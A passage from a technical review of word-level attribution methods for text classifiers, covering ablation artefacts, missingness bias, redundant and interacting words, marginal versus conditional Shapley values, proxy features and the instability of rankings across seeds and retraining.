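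The best rule for removing words also depends on the model. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) studied a new type of language model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of options without writing any text, which companies use for jobs such as policy checks and triage. For the smallest of these models, Tev1-0.8B, deleting random words from pairs of sentences lowered confidence by an average of 0.195, while replacing them with the string "[MASK]" lowered it by 0.297. In the three other comparisons, "[MASK]" lowered confidence 1.5 to 2 times as much as deletion did. Delaunay attributes this to the symbol's absence from the general training of these models, unlike that of BERT. An auditor who follows the advice for BERT could therefore lower a newer classifier's confidence more than deletion would.

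### When ablation favours one label

The damage often pushes predictions toward particular labels, which is called missingness bias. A program can't average this bias away over many deletions, as it could with random errors. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) introduced the term for images in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. As they blacked out more squares of each photograph, a standard network increasingly predicted "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle", which the black squares look a bit like, whatever the photograph showed.

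Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure the bias with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Let $p_k$ be the share of intact texts that the classifier assigns to label $k$, and let $q_k$ be the share of ablated texts:

$$\text{bias} = \sum_k q_k \ln\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

Suppose a classifier labels 500 of 1,000 intact messages as threats. After random deletions, it labels 900 of them as threats. The bias is

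$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368$$

If it still labelled 500 as threats, the bias would be zero, even if these were a completely different 500. The measure can also be above zero when nothing is wrong. If only a tenth of messages are threats and a program deletes every word, a sensible classifier will label all of them "no threat", because that is the best guess without evidence. The bias would then be ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105.

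Comparing average probabilities is a fairer check. When deletions are random, an ideal classifier becomes less certain about individual messages, but its average probability of "threat" stays the same. If the average rises from 0.10 to 0.30, ablation itself is adding 0.20. Leave-one-out subtracts the output on the ablated text, so each score is about 0.20 too low. If every deletion added exactly 0.20, the ranking would stay the same, although some scores would have the wrong sign. If deleting a verb adds more than deleting an adverb, the ranking can change too.

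Experiments on recent language models suggest that removing words from sentences is harder than Jain and colleagues assumed. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the nouns from RTE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether one text implies another, and recorded how often each model gave its most common answer.

| Model | Intact text | Without nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 64% | 99% |
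| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59% | 93% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51% | 90% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 60% | 71% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 62% | 60% |

For Qwen3.8-27B, the bias is 0.35 or 0.38, depending on whether the most common answer was the same in both cases. Such a large shift is not inevitable, since the OLMo models shift less.

The difference between ablated texts and training texts can make the removed words look more informative than they were. On MNLI with the nouns removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro seemed to keep only 22 percent of its above-chance accuracy. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for the model's general preference for one answer, the figure rose to 49 percent.

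It can also distort explanations differently for different labels. In another experiment, they damaged the evidence passages for yes-or-no questions about biomedicine. Most of the models answered "yes" more often as the evidence got worse. They therefore stayed right on nearly all the questions whose answer was "yes", and made almost all their new mistakes on those whose answer was "no". Deleting words from the evidence behind a "yes" will seldom change such a model's answer, so those words will look unimportant. Words in the evidence behind a "no" will look important partly because any damage favours "yes".

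### Confidence on meaningless remnants

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) found that older models often stayed confident when a text stopped making sense. They took questions about a paragraph, questions about a picture, and the second sentence in SNLI pairs, and repeatedly removed one of the words that the model's gradient rated least important, for as long as the prediction stayed the same. On average, about two words were left.

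Feng and colleagues gave a model a paragraph saying that Nikola Tesla had used John Jacob Astor's money for experiments in Colorado Springs. When they cut the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did", the model gave the same correct answer and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People's score on the paragraph questions fell from 81 to 32 when the questions were shortened this way, and their accuracy on shortened SNLI pairs where the first sentence implies the second fell from 76 to 28 percent. Asked to choose between the shortened texts and random words from the same text, people chose each about equally often.

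Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. Training rewards a model for giving the correct label a high probability and includes no texts for which every label would be unjustified. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) report a related problem in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*. They find that the confidence of common classifiers for images and tables is a poor guide to their accuracy on the altered inputs used to produce explanations.

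However, the remnants are extreme cases, because the procedure searches for deletions that leave the prediction intact. Random deletions should produce fewer of them. The models also still had the whole paragraph, picture or first sentence, and could sometimes have found the answer there without the question.

Current models can also be more confident about a fragment than about the full text. Delaunay gave Tev1-0.8B short invented notes about emergency patients and asked whether each patient needed immediate care. When Delaunay kept only the words that one Shapley method ranked highest, the model's confidence in its original answer was on average 0.12 higher than for the full note. These fragments may still be meaningful, since a few words about a seizure or very low blood pressure could justify an urgent response. Delaunay thinks the irrelevant sentences in the full notes had lowered the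 model's confidence.

Large language models can also answer correctly without the evidence by using information from their training. In the biomedical experiment, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the evidence passages entirely, and the models kept 64 to 89 percent of their above-chance ability to separate "yes" questions from "no" questions. The researchers found no sign that the models had memorised the test and attribute the result to general biomedical knowledge. Premise 2 fails here in a different way, because deleting a passage does not remove information the model also learned in training. The words in the passage may score close to zero even if the model would have used them.

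### Removing one word or half the text

How much these problems matter depends heavily on how many words a method removes. Leave-one-out removes only one. By default, LIME removes a random number of words, about half on average. It might reduce the threat about lunch to "lunch I you". When a program computing Shapley values adds the word it is scoring, half of the other words are missing on average.

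Integrated Gradients doesn't delete words, but it also runs the classifier on inputs unlike its training texts. The path from a list of zeros to the real text passes through embeddings that don't correspond to any word. After comparing replacement rules, Hase and colleagues used mask tokens as the baseline instead of zeros. Only the plain gradient and gradient times input are computed entirely at the original text.

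Sridhar and colleagues report that missingness bias is strongly related to the share of the input that is missing. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B answered medical exam questions with up to 90 percent of the words replaced by a placeholder.

Small deletions seem to do much less harm. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed every determiner (words such as "the" and "a"), six language models kept 91 to 95 percent of their above-chance performance on MNLI and ANLI, a harder test of the same kind. When pronouns were removed, the models kept 92 to 99 percent. Many of the resulting sentences are ungrammatical, so bad grammar alone probably has little effect on these models. But these percentages are averages over thousands of texts, and an individual decision could be more fragile.

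A ranking can itself provide some evidence of whether damaged grammar explains its scores. In the table for the threat about lunch, deleting "Touch" also breaks the sentence but lowers the probability by only 0.01, so damaged grammar is unlikely to explain most of the 0.77 for "kill". It could easily explain the 0.05 for "I" and the 0.02 for "again", so the order of the lower-ranked words means little. For leave-one-out, Premise 2 is therefore a reasonable approximation when a score is large and similar deletions have little effect. It is much harder to defend for LIME and Shapley values unless someone has checked how the classifier behaves on heavily ablated texts, or has used a method such as *LIME-LLM* (2026), which fills the gaps with fluent text.

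Leave-one-out can still miss redundant words such as "kill" and "murder", because a method has to remove both to find that either mattered. Methods that remove both rely on the texts for which the classifier's output is least trustworthy.

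## When words depend on one another

Premise 3, that words can be scored separately even though they depend on one another, is hard to judge because people use "correlation" to mean at least three different relationships.

Redundancy is a relationship between words in one text. If a message contains both "wire" and "transfer", either may be enough to show that the message is about moving money. Interaction is a property of the classifier in which one word's effect on the output depends on whether another word is present, as with "not" and "good" in the review example. Co-occurrence is a pattern in a population of texts, such as "Hong" nearly always appearing with "Kong".

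Two words can seem redundant to a reader without interacting in the classifier. If a classifier adds 3 to its logit for "wire" and another 3 for "transfer", the words don't interact, and leave-one-out on the logit gives each its full 3. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024) make a similar distinction for global importance scores in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*. They prove that a feature's score, though a single number, splits in exactly one way into the feature's standalone contribution, a part due to interactions and a part due to statistical dependence.

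### Two words with the same evidence

Suppose the bank's filter now computes

$$z = -3 + 6\cdot\max(\text{wire}, \text{transfer}) + 2\cdot\text{urgent}$$

The maximum is 1 if at least one of the two words is present, so adding the other doesn't change it. A message with all three words has a logit of 5 and a fraud probability of 0.993.

| Score on the probability | wire | transfer | urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
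| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0.041 |
| Shapley value | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.101 |
| LIME | 0.262 | 0.262 | 0.061 |

(LIME has the same settings as in the earlier fraud example.)

Leave-one-out ranks "urgent" first, although it is the weakest cue. Deleting "urgent" leaves the probability at 0.953, whereas deleting both "wire" and "transfer" lowers it to 0.269. An investigator who saw only the leave-one-out row would wrongly conclude that the filter reacted to the urgent tone.

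The two zeros are accurate. The filter would still have returned 0.993 without "wire". But it is easy to wrongly infer that the word played no part, because people read the bottom of a ranking as a list of words the classifier ignored. A high leave-one-out score is therefore safer to interpret than a low one.

Shapley values and LIME do better here because they also use texts from which both words are missing. However, they divide the credit among equivalent words, so each word scores lower when the message contains more of them. On the logit, the Shapley values are 3 for "wire", 3 for "transfer" and 2 for "urgent". If the filter treated four words as equivalent and the message contained all four, each would score 1.5, and "urgent" would rank first again.

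*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite problem, that duplicated passages can inflate ablation scores because each copy is one more thing for the program to remove. Copies get too much credit in total if the model adds up their effects, but too little under leave-one-out if one copy is enough for the model's decision. The paper's score, RISE, credits a passage only for what the rest of the text does not already supply. This prevents double counting, but in the fraud message it would presumably rank "urgent" above "wire" and "transfer", since either of those words makes the other unnecessary.

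### Words that work together

The size of an interaction between words $i$ and $j$, with the other words left out, is

$$I_{ij} = u(\{i,j\}) - u(\{i\}) - u(\{j\}) + u(\varnothing)$$

The interaction between two words is zero if their effects add up. On the logit, it is +4 for "not" and "good" in the review classifier and −6 for "wire" and "transfer" in the filter. A ranking scores only single words, so each method has to assign the pair's interaction to individual words. Shapley values give half of the +4 to each word, while leave-one-out gives the full +4 to each. This is why the two methods gave "good" opposite signs.

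Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, give the example of a film review that says "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words gave positive scores to both "never" and "fails". Those scores are defensible for this sentence, but a reader could easily conclude that the classifier treats "fails" as praise. SPEX, which searches for sets of words that jointly affect the output, identified "never fails" as a unit.

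A second example shows what a joint score can add. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1 percent of the time. According to SHAP, the two occurrences of "trolley" contributed most to the wrong answer. SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", which are the words the altered puzzle shares with the famous one. This suggests that the model was answering the famous version from its training data. That is only a hypothesis, but it would be hard to reach from the SHAP scores alone.

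In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) studied a small encoder that classified film reviews of 256 to 512 words. They masked random sets of words and fitted two kinds of approximation to the classifier's outputs, one with a single coefficient per word and one that also included interactions between words. Then they tested how well each predicted the classifier's output on new masked versions. The single-word approximation stopped improving as they added data, while the one with interactions kept getting better. Across four datasets, which also covered question answering and image captions, including interactions improved the fit by roughly 15 to 25 percent.

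This is good evidence that single-word scores leave something out, but how much is uncertain. The random masks hide about half of each review, and classifiers are least reliable on texts with that much missing. Some of the interactions may therefore come from the classifier reacting to mask tokens rather than to language.

For the strongest interactions, Butler and colleagues also checked whether the sets with one word fewer were among the strongest effects, and on average more than 80 percent were. So words that matter jointly tend to matter individually too, and a ranking will often include the right words, even though it can't show that they work together.

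### Filling in a missing word

Co-occurrence affects a score through the value function, the rule that says what the model's output is when only some of the words are known. If $x$ is the actual text, $X$ a random text from the population, and $\bar S$ the set of words that are not in $S$, the two main rules are

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = E\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big] \qquad\qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = E\big[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

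The marginal and conditional rules both average the output over possible values of the missing words. The marginal rule draws those values from the whole population, regardless of the known words. The conditional rule draws them only from texts that contain the known words. Sarpong and Commey note that the two rules give the same result only if the features are independent. They treat a fixed filler, such as the mask token that many text tools put in every gap, as a special case of the marginal rule.

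Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with a model that has two inputs and uses only one. Suppose a scam classifier outputs 1 if a message contains "gift" and 0 otherwise. It ignores "card", but in its data the two words always appear together, in half of all messages. For a message that contains both, the value functions are:

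| Words known | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| gift | 1 | 1 |
| card | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Only the third row differs. Under the conditional rule, knowing that "card" is present means that "gift" must be present too, so the expected output is 1. Averaging over the two orders in which the words can arrive gives these Shapley values:

$$\text{marginal:}\quad \phi_{\text{gift}} = \tfrac12(0.5)+\tfrac12(0.5) = 0.5, \qquad \phi_{\text{card}} = \tfrac12(0)+\tfrac12(0) = 0$$

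$$\text{conditional:}\quad \phi_{\text{gift}} = \tfrac12(0.5)+\tfrac12(0) = 0.25, \qquad \phi_{\text{card}} = \tfrac12(0.5)+\tfrac12(0) = 0.25$$

So the conditional rule gives half of the credit to "card", which the classifier never uses. As Janzing and colleagues point out, the guarantee that a word scores zero if it never changes anything applies to the value function, not to the classifier. "Card" does change the conditional value function, so it can receive credit without breaking the guarantee.

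The effect grows with the strength of the dependence. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, works it out for a linear model $f = \beta_0 + \beta_1 X_1 + \beta_2 X_2$ whose inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. The conditional score of the first input is

$$\phi_1 = \Big(\beta_1 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\beta_2\Big)x_1 - \tfrac{\rho}{2}\beta_1 x_2$$

If the model ignores $X_1$, then $\beta_1 = 0$, but the score is still $\tfrac{\rho}{2}\beta_2 x_1$, which is zero only when the correlation $\rho$ is zero.

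### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal rule with a causal argument. They distinguish a feature of the world from the number a program receives as input. Features of the world may influence one another, but changing one word in a classifier's input does not change the other words. To find an input's effect on the output, they argue, one should set that input and average over the usual values of the others, as the marginal rule does. Rozenfeld adds that, with two features, the conditional score is the average of two opposite causal stories, one in which the first feature produces the second and one in which the second produces the first. In the scam classifier, neither word produces the other.

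However, the marginal rule can require outputs for inputs that never occur, such as Rozenfeld's example of a person under 16 with a driver's licence. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) object that the explanation then depends partly on how the model behaves on inputs unlike those it was trained on. They cite an attack by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real cases but not on the artificial ones that SHAP's sampling produces, so the explanations look fair. Conditional values are much less exposed to this problem, but they require an estimate of how the features depend on one another. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between marginal and conditional values a catch-22.

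In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reply that each rule suits a different purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by each kind of Shapley value, and set the top features to their averages one at a time. Changes chosen by marginal scores lowered the predicted risk much more than those chosen by conditional scores. In another experiment, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. The conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal scores did.

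The loan result was almost inevitable, because the test repeated the operation that defined the score. In a linear model, a feature's marginal Shapley value is $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, where $\mu_i$ is the feature's average, and setting the feature to its average changes the output by exactly that amount. The gene experiment is more informative, but when Chen and colleagues fitted a model that spreads its weight over correlated genes, marginal scores recovered the genes better too. So part of the conditional rule's advantage came from compensating for a model that had put its weight arbitrarily on some near-duplicate genes rather than others.

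The dispute continues. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard. SHAP's original definition was also conditional, but Janzing and colleagues note that the software approximated it with marginal averages, so readers can't tell which version produced a ranking just from knowing that it came from SHAP.

The marginal rule is better suited to a disputed decision. Someone accused of sending a scam message wants to know which words affected this classifier's output, and a positive conditional score doesn't show that a word affected it at all. But the marginal rule depends on outputs for unrealistic texts, which brings back the problem with Premise 2. Conditional values reduce that problem but weaken Premise 1.

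### Keeping to realistic texts

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, try to combine the advantages. Their method, ManifoldShap, fills in missing features as the marginal rule does, but discards combinations outside a set $Z$ of realistic inputs:

$$v(S) = E\big[f(X)\mid do(X_S = x_S),\ X\in Z\big]$$

Here $do$ means setting the features in $S$ by hand instead of observing them. In practice, a second classifier, trained to recognise realistic inputs, determines what belongs to $Z$. Changing the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs then no longer affects the scores, so an attack like the one above should fail.

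Restricting the marginal rule to realistic texts has limits, because it turns the rule into the conditional rule when the dependence between words is perfect. In the scam example, if "gift" and "card" always appear together, a realistic message contains both or neither. Once a program sets "card" to present, the only realistic message left also contains "gift", so the unused word gets 0.25 again.

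The restriction does help when the words depend less strongly on each other. Suppose each word appears in half of all messages, and 90 percent of the messages with one also contain the other. The conditional scores are 0.30 for "gift" and 0.20 for "card". ManifoldShap gives 0.5 and 0, like the marginal rule, if $Z$ includes the rare messages with only one of the words, and 0.25 each if $Z$ excludes them. So the scores depend on how rare a text has to be to count as unrealistic, and text has no natural cutoff because almost every long message is unique.

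Another proposal, which Taufiq and colleagues criticise, multiplies the model's output by the probability of the input, so that unlikely inputs count for less. The scores then describe this product instead of the model. For example, with two independent standard normal inputs and a model equal to $\exp(x_1^2/2)$, the probability cancels the dependence on $x_1$, so $x_1$ scores zero even though it is the only input the model uses.

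For text, the conditional rule needs the probability of the missing words given the remaining ones, which is roughly what a language model estimates when it fills in gaps.

### Adding a duplicate changes the other scores

Kumar and colleagues found a further problem, which begins with the choice of features. Suppose a model has features A and B, and someone adds C, an exact copy of B. Under the conditional rule, knowing B, C or both gives the same information. Let $\Delta(A\mid S)$ be the gain from adding A when $S$ is already known.

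Three features can arrive in six orders. A comes first in two of them and gains $\Delta(A\mid\varnothing)$. In the other four, B or C is already there, so A gains $\Delta(A\mid B)$. B gains something only if it arrives before its copy. It comes first in two orders, and in one it comes after A and before C. This gives

$$\phi(A) = \tfrac13\Delta(A\mid\varnothing) + \tfrac23\Delta(A\mid B), \qquad \phi(B)=\phi(C)= \tfrac13\Delta(B\mid\varnothing) + \tfrac16\Delta(B\mid A)$$

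Without C there are only two orders:

$$\phi'(A) = \tfrac12\Delta(A\mid\varnothing) + \tfrac12\Delta(A\mid B), \qquad \phi'(B)= \tfrac12\Delta(B\mid\varnothing) + \tfrac12\Delta(B\mid A)$$

Subtracting one from the other shows what the copy does to A:

$$\phi(A)-\phi'(A) = \tfrac16\big[\Delta(A\mid B)-\Delta(A\mid\varnothing)\big]$$

Adding word B to a text changes word A's score unless A contributes as much with B as without it. The score falls if the two words overlap and rises if they reinforce each other.

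The fraud filter satisfies the same equations when a program simply deletes words, because "wire", "transfer" and both together have the same effect. Its Shapley values can therefore illustrate the result:

| Message contains | Probability of fraud | wire | transfer | urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wire, urgent | 0.993 | 0.815 | – | 0.131 |
| wire, transfer, urgent | 0.993 | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.101 |

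Adding "transfer" leaves the output unchanged but reduces the score of "wire" by nearly half and that of "urgent" by almost a quarter. The scores of "wire" and "transfer" add up to 0.845, which differs from the score of "wire" alone.

Kumar and colleagues discuss a fix by Frye and colleagues, which uses only feature orders in which causes come before their effects, so that a copy of another feature scores zero. This requires knowing which feature is the cause, and that question rarely has an answer for two words in a sentence.

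This problem is common in text classifiers because tokenizers cut words into pieces that depend on one another almost completely. Suppose a word adds 6 to the logit, the tokenizer cuts it into four pieces, and the classifier recognises it only if all four are present. Leave-one-out gives each piece 6, so their scores add up to 24. Shapley values give each piece 1.5, which adds up to the correct total, but a ranking of single tokens would place every piece below a one-token word that adds only 2. If any one piece is enough for the classifier to recognise the word, leave-one-out gives all four pieces zero. Scores are most likely to be distorted for rare names, misspellings and words from less common languages, because tokenizers usually cut these into more pieces than everyday English words.

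### Proxies for protected traits

People also use rankings to check whether a classifier relies on a protected trait such as gender or race. Kumar and colleagues imagine a sensitive feature and a harmless-looking one that always occurs with it. Two auditors of the same model will get different importance figures for the sensitive feature if only one of them counts the harmless-looking feature separately.

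The choice of value function matters even more. Suppose a program that screens job applications uses the word "sorority" and ignores "she", in data where the two always appear together. By the same arithmetic as for "gift" and "card", the marginal rule gives "she" a score of zero, so an auditor who looks only for gendered pronouns will find nothing. The conditional rule gives "she" half the credit. Chen and colleagues saw this effect in real health data, where conditional scores gave credit to body mass index in a mortality model trained without it. They suggest this could help detect hidden reliance on an excluded trait.

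It would also produce false alarms. If the program relied on a legitimate qualification that happens to be more common among women, "she" would get conditional credit as well. Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, partly address this by splitting each conditional score into a direct part and a part that comes through other features. In the screening example, all 0.25 for "sorority" is direct, and all 0.25 for "she" comes through "sorority". An auditor can then see that the program does not use the pronoun but that its output still varies with gender. Whether that is unfair depends on whether the word the program does use describes a legitimate qualification.

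*Does Robustness Improve Fairness?* (2021) audits classifiers for toxic comments and for biographies by counting the gender words among LIME's top features. The count fell from 626 to 500 with one training method meant to make a model less sensitive to word substitutions, and to 429 with another. The paper takes this as a sign that the models relied less on protected attributes. That may be right, but the count would also fall if a model had switched from relying on "she" to relying on a proxy that wasn't listed as a gender word.

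Redundancy can also hide a classifier's use of gender. A biography may contain "she", "her" and a woman's first name, and if any one of these is enough for the classifier, leave-one-out gives all of them scores near zero. In other texts the trait isn't tied to any particular word, for example when a classifier responds to spelling or dialect, so a word ranking cannot list it.

### Scoring phrases and sentences

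One remedy is to remove dependent words together. If a program treats "wire" and "transfer" as one unit, leave-one-out gives the unit 0.724 and "urgent" 0.041, which matches the formula far better than the original ranking did. This works only if the program groups the right words. Grouping "transfer" with "urgent" gives that pair only 0.041, and "wire" still gets zero.

Sentences are the easiest units to define. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) compared sentence scores with token scores for film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles. A sentence score can be the sum of the sentence's token scores, or a Shapley value computed directly by removing whole sentences. Zafar and colleagues justify the addition partly by assuming that features are independent. Without that assumption, the two methods can give different scores. In the fraud filter, the scores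 of "wire" and "transfer" add up to 0.845, but as a single unit they get 0.815.

The direct method also gave steadier results. When Zafar and colleagues ran SHAP ten times on the same text, the top quarter of sentences overlapped more between runs than the top quarter of tokens, for every model and dataset. Adding up token scores often made sentence rankings less steady than token rankings. Some of the direct method's advantage comes from having fewer units. Two random choices of one sentence out of four agree a quarter of the time, while two random quarters of a long list of tokens overlap by only about 14 percent. Most of the gains were far larger than that difference. However, sentence rankings did worse on the Wikipedia articles when Zafar and colleagues compared retrained copies of a classifier.

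Zafar and colleagues then asked paid annotators to label texts with highlighted tokens, highlighted sentences or no highlights.

| Share of texts labelled correctly | No highlights | Tokens | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Wikipedia articles | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

Their tests don't support their conclusion that sentences are significantly more effective than tokens. The difference in accuracy did not reach their threshold for significance on either dataset, and on film reviews, people did best with no highlights. The experiment also measures usefulness, not faithfulness.

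The main drawback of sentence scores is their lack of detail. A student disputing an alert about a two-sentence message gains little from learning that the second sentence mattered. Scores for phrases would be more informative, but someone has to find the phrases that matter. A 200-word post has 19,900 pairs of words and more than 1.3 million triples, so testing them all is impractical.

Some methods look for the groups automatically. In *How does this interaction affect me?*, Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) detect interactions and score each one as a unit. They report that their results are more interpretable than those of comparable methods when judged against human annotations, which is mainly evidence of plausibility. The same caution applies to the best-known success of SPEX, which picked out from 128 sentences the three that people had marked as necessary to answer a question. That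 result is somewhat stronger evidence, because a model that answers from the text would need those three sentences.

ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX, but with Butler and colleagues' settings, a 256-word review still takes between 4,096 and 16,384 runs. Their approximations also used about 200 terms to reach full accuracy. Few moderators would read 200 scores for sets of words, so a short explanation has to drop most of them and lose the accuracy they provided.

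*Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that avoids the extra runs. It scores a group of related features, such as synonyms, by how consistently they rise and fall with the model's output across a dataset. This is quick and prevents synonyms from splitting the credit, but it doesn't measure whether the model uses those features. In the scam example, "card" would get the highest possible score because it moves exactly in step with the output.

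A more modest check is practical for a single disputed decision. Someone can list the words and phrases in the message that express the same idea, delete them together, and compare the drop in the classifier's output with the drop from deleting single words. The list should not come only from the top of the ranking, because the two words that mattered most in the fraud message both had a leave-one-out score of zero.

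## Whether the ranking survives retraining and recomputation

Premise 4 is that a ranking does not depend on accidents of training or computation. LIME and most Shapley estimates use a random sample of ablated texts, so two runs on the same message can produce different rankings. A slight edit to the message can also change the ranking, as can retraining the classifier with a new random seed, which may produce a copy that returns the same labels but relies on different words.

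### Running the same explanation twice

Gradients and leave-one-out involve no sampling, so they give the same scores every time. KernelSHAP, a common way to approximate Shapley values, runs the classifier on randomly chosen ablated texts and fits a weighted additive model to the outputs, much as LIME does. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, measured how much its rankings depend on which ablated texts are chosen. They used one fixed BERT classifier for each of two tasks, Yelp-Polarity (positive and negative restaurant reviews) and MNLI, and explained 500 examples from each task five times with different seeds. They compared the runs with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

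| Ablated texts per explanation | Yelp: correlation | Yelp: shared words in top five | MNLI: correlation | MNLI: shared words in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 1.09 | 0.24 | 1.79 |
| 2,000 | 0.37 | 2.45 | 0.52 | 3.19 |
| 8,000 | 0.63 | 3.73 | 0.76 | 4.08 |

With 200 ablated texts, two explanations of the same Yelp review shared about one of their top five words. The correlations may overstate the instability, because most words in a review score near zero and their order hardly matters, but that does not explain the low top-five overlap. Yang and colleagues treat a correlation above 0.40 as acceptable, which is a low threshold for an explanation a person might cite in an appeal. On Yelp, explanations using 2,000 ablated texts, which took 33 seconds per review, fell just short of it. The studies of dementia transcripts and medical abstracts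 described earlier limited SHAP to 500 and 1,000 evaluations per text, respectively. SHAP has several estimators, so the Yelp figures may not apply to those studies, but neither limit is clearly high enough.

Rankings are less stable for longer texts, and the decline is already clear at 20 tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest that a few words or short phrases often decide the label, and that a random sample of a long text easily misses the combinations that matter. A different estimator, which adds words in 25 random orders, reached correlations of 0.84 on Yelp and 0.75 on MNLI. It runs the classifier about 5,000 times for a 200-token text.

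The same arithmetic limits LIME. Suppose it deletes each word with probability one half, weights all the resulting texts equally, and fits an additive model whose predictions typically differ from the classifier's output by 0.2. The standard error of a word's score is then about $2\times0.2/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ texts, which is 0.035 for 128 texts and 0.013 for 1,000. With 128 texts, LIME cannot reliably order two words whose scores differ by 0.02, and halving the standard error takes four times as many texts.

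Yang and colleagues propose training a second network to predict the Shapley values directly. It is about 60 times faster than KernelSHAP with 200 ablated texts, and it always gives the same answer for the same text. That answer can still be inaccurate. The predicted rankings had a correlation of only 0.61 with the better estimates on Yelp and 0.42 on MNLI.

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, found that changing only an attribution method's random seed could change the explanation of an image classifier's decision, although the explanations' average accuracy over the dataset did not reveal this. When a single decision is disputed, the obvious precaution is to run the explanation several times and report only the part of the ranking that stays the same.

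### Small edits to the message

A ranking can change after an edit without being wrong. In the fraud filter with interchangeable words, adding "transfer" reduced the leave-one-out score of "wire" from 0.724 to zero, because "wire" was no longer necessary. A change in scores would be more worrying if the classifier's behaviour around the message stayed the same.

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove limits on how much an edit to the text can change ablation scores. Let $L$ be the maximum rate at which the classifier's output changes with the embeddings, and let $\delta$ be the distance the edit shifts them. If the replacement rule uses a fixed filler or the marginal distribution, the output on any ablated version of the text changes by at most $L\delta$. A leave-one-out score is the difference between two outputs, so it changes by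 at most $2L\delta$. The limit for the conditional rule is looser, because an edit can also change which words are likely to fill the gaps.

These results show that a smoother classifier, one with a smaller $L$, has steadier ablation scores, and Lin and colleagues' experiments support this. The results are less useful for checking a particular ranking, because replacing a word can change its embedding a lot and $L$ can be very large for a deep network. The limits also apply to the scores, not their order, so two words with nearly equal scores can swap places after a tiny change.

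### Retraining the classifier

Zafar and colleagues ran two tests on four BERT-type encoders, using financial headlines, single sentences from film reviews, whole film reviews and short biographies. In the first, they trained two copies of each classifier from the same pretrained encoder but with different starting values in the layers above it, and explained only the texts on which the copies agreed. In the second, they compared a trained classifier with an "untrained" one, whose final layers had random values. The table shows the average overlap between the top quarters of the two rankings, calculated as for the medical abstracts. Random rankings would score about 0.14.

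| Method | Two trained copies | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy inputs) | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 |

Overlaps of 0.56 and 0.68 mean that the copies share about 72 and 81 percent of their top tokens, so retraining changes roughly 19 to 28 percent of them. That is a substantial change, but the rankings are still far from random. Some of the change in KernelSHAP's rankings comes from its own sampling noise. Zafar and colleagues mention redundant words as one possible cause of the changes.

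The gradient methods' results for the untrained classifier look worse, but "untrained" is misleading because Zafar and colleagues randomised only the layers above the encoder, which was the same in both classifiers. The gradient scores also ignored direction, and they may mostly reflect which tokens that encoder is sensitive to. Still, if a ranking hardly changes when the final layers are randomised, it can't explain much about what those layers learned.

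Zafar and colleagues also found that deleting an untrained classifier's top-ranked words changed its prediction sooner than deleting random words did. They count this as a failure of the ranking methods, but even a network with random final layers depends on some words more than others, so a faithful ranking should do better than a random one on this test.

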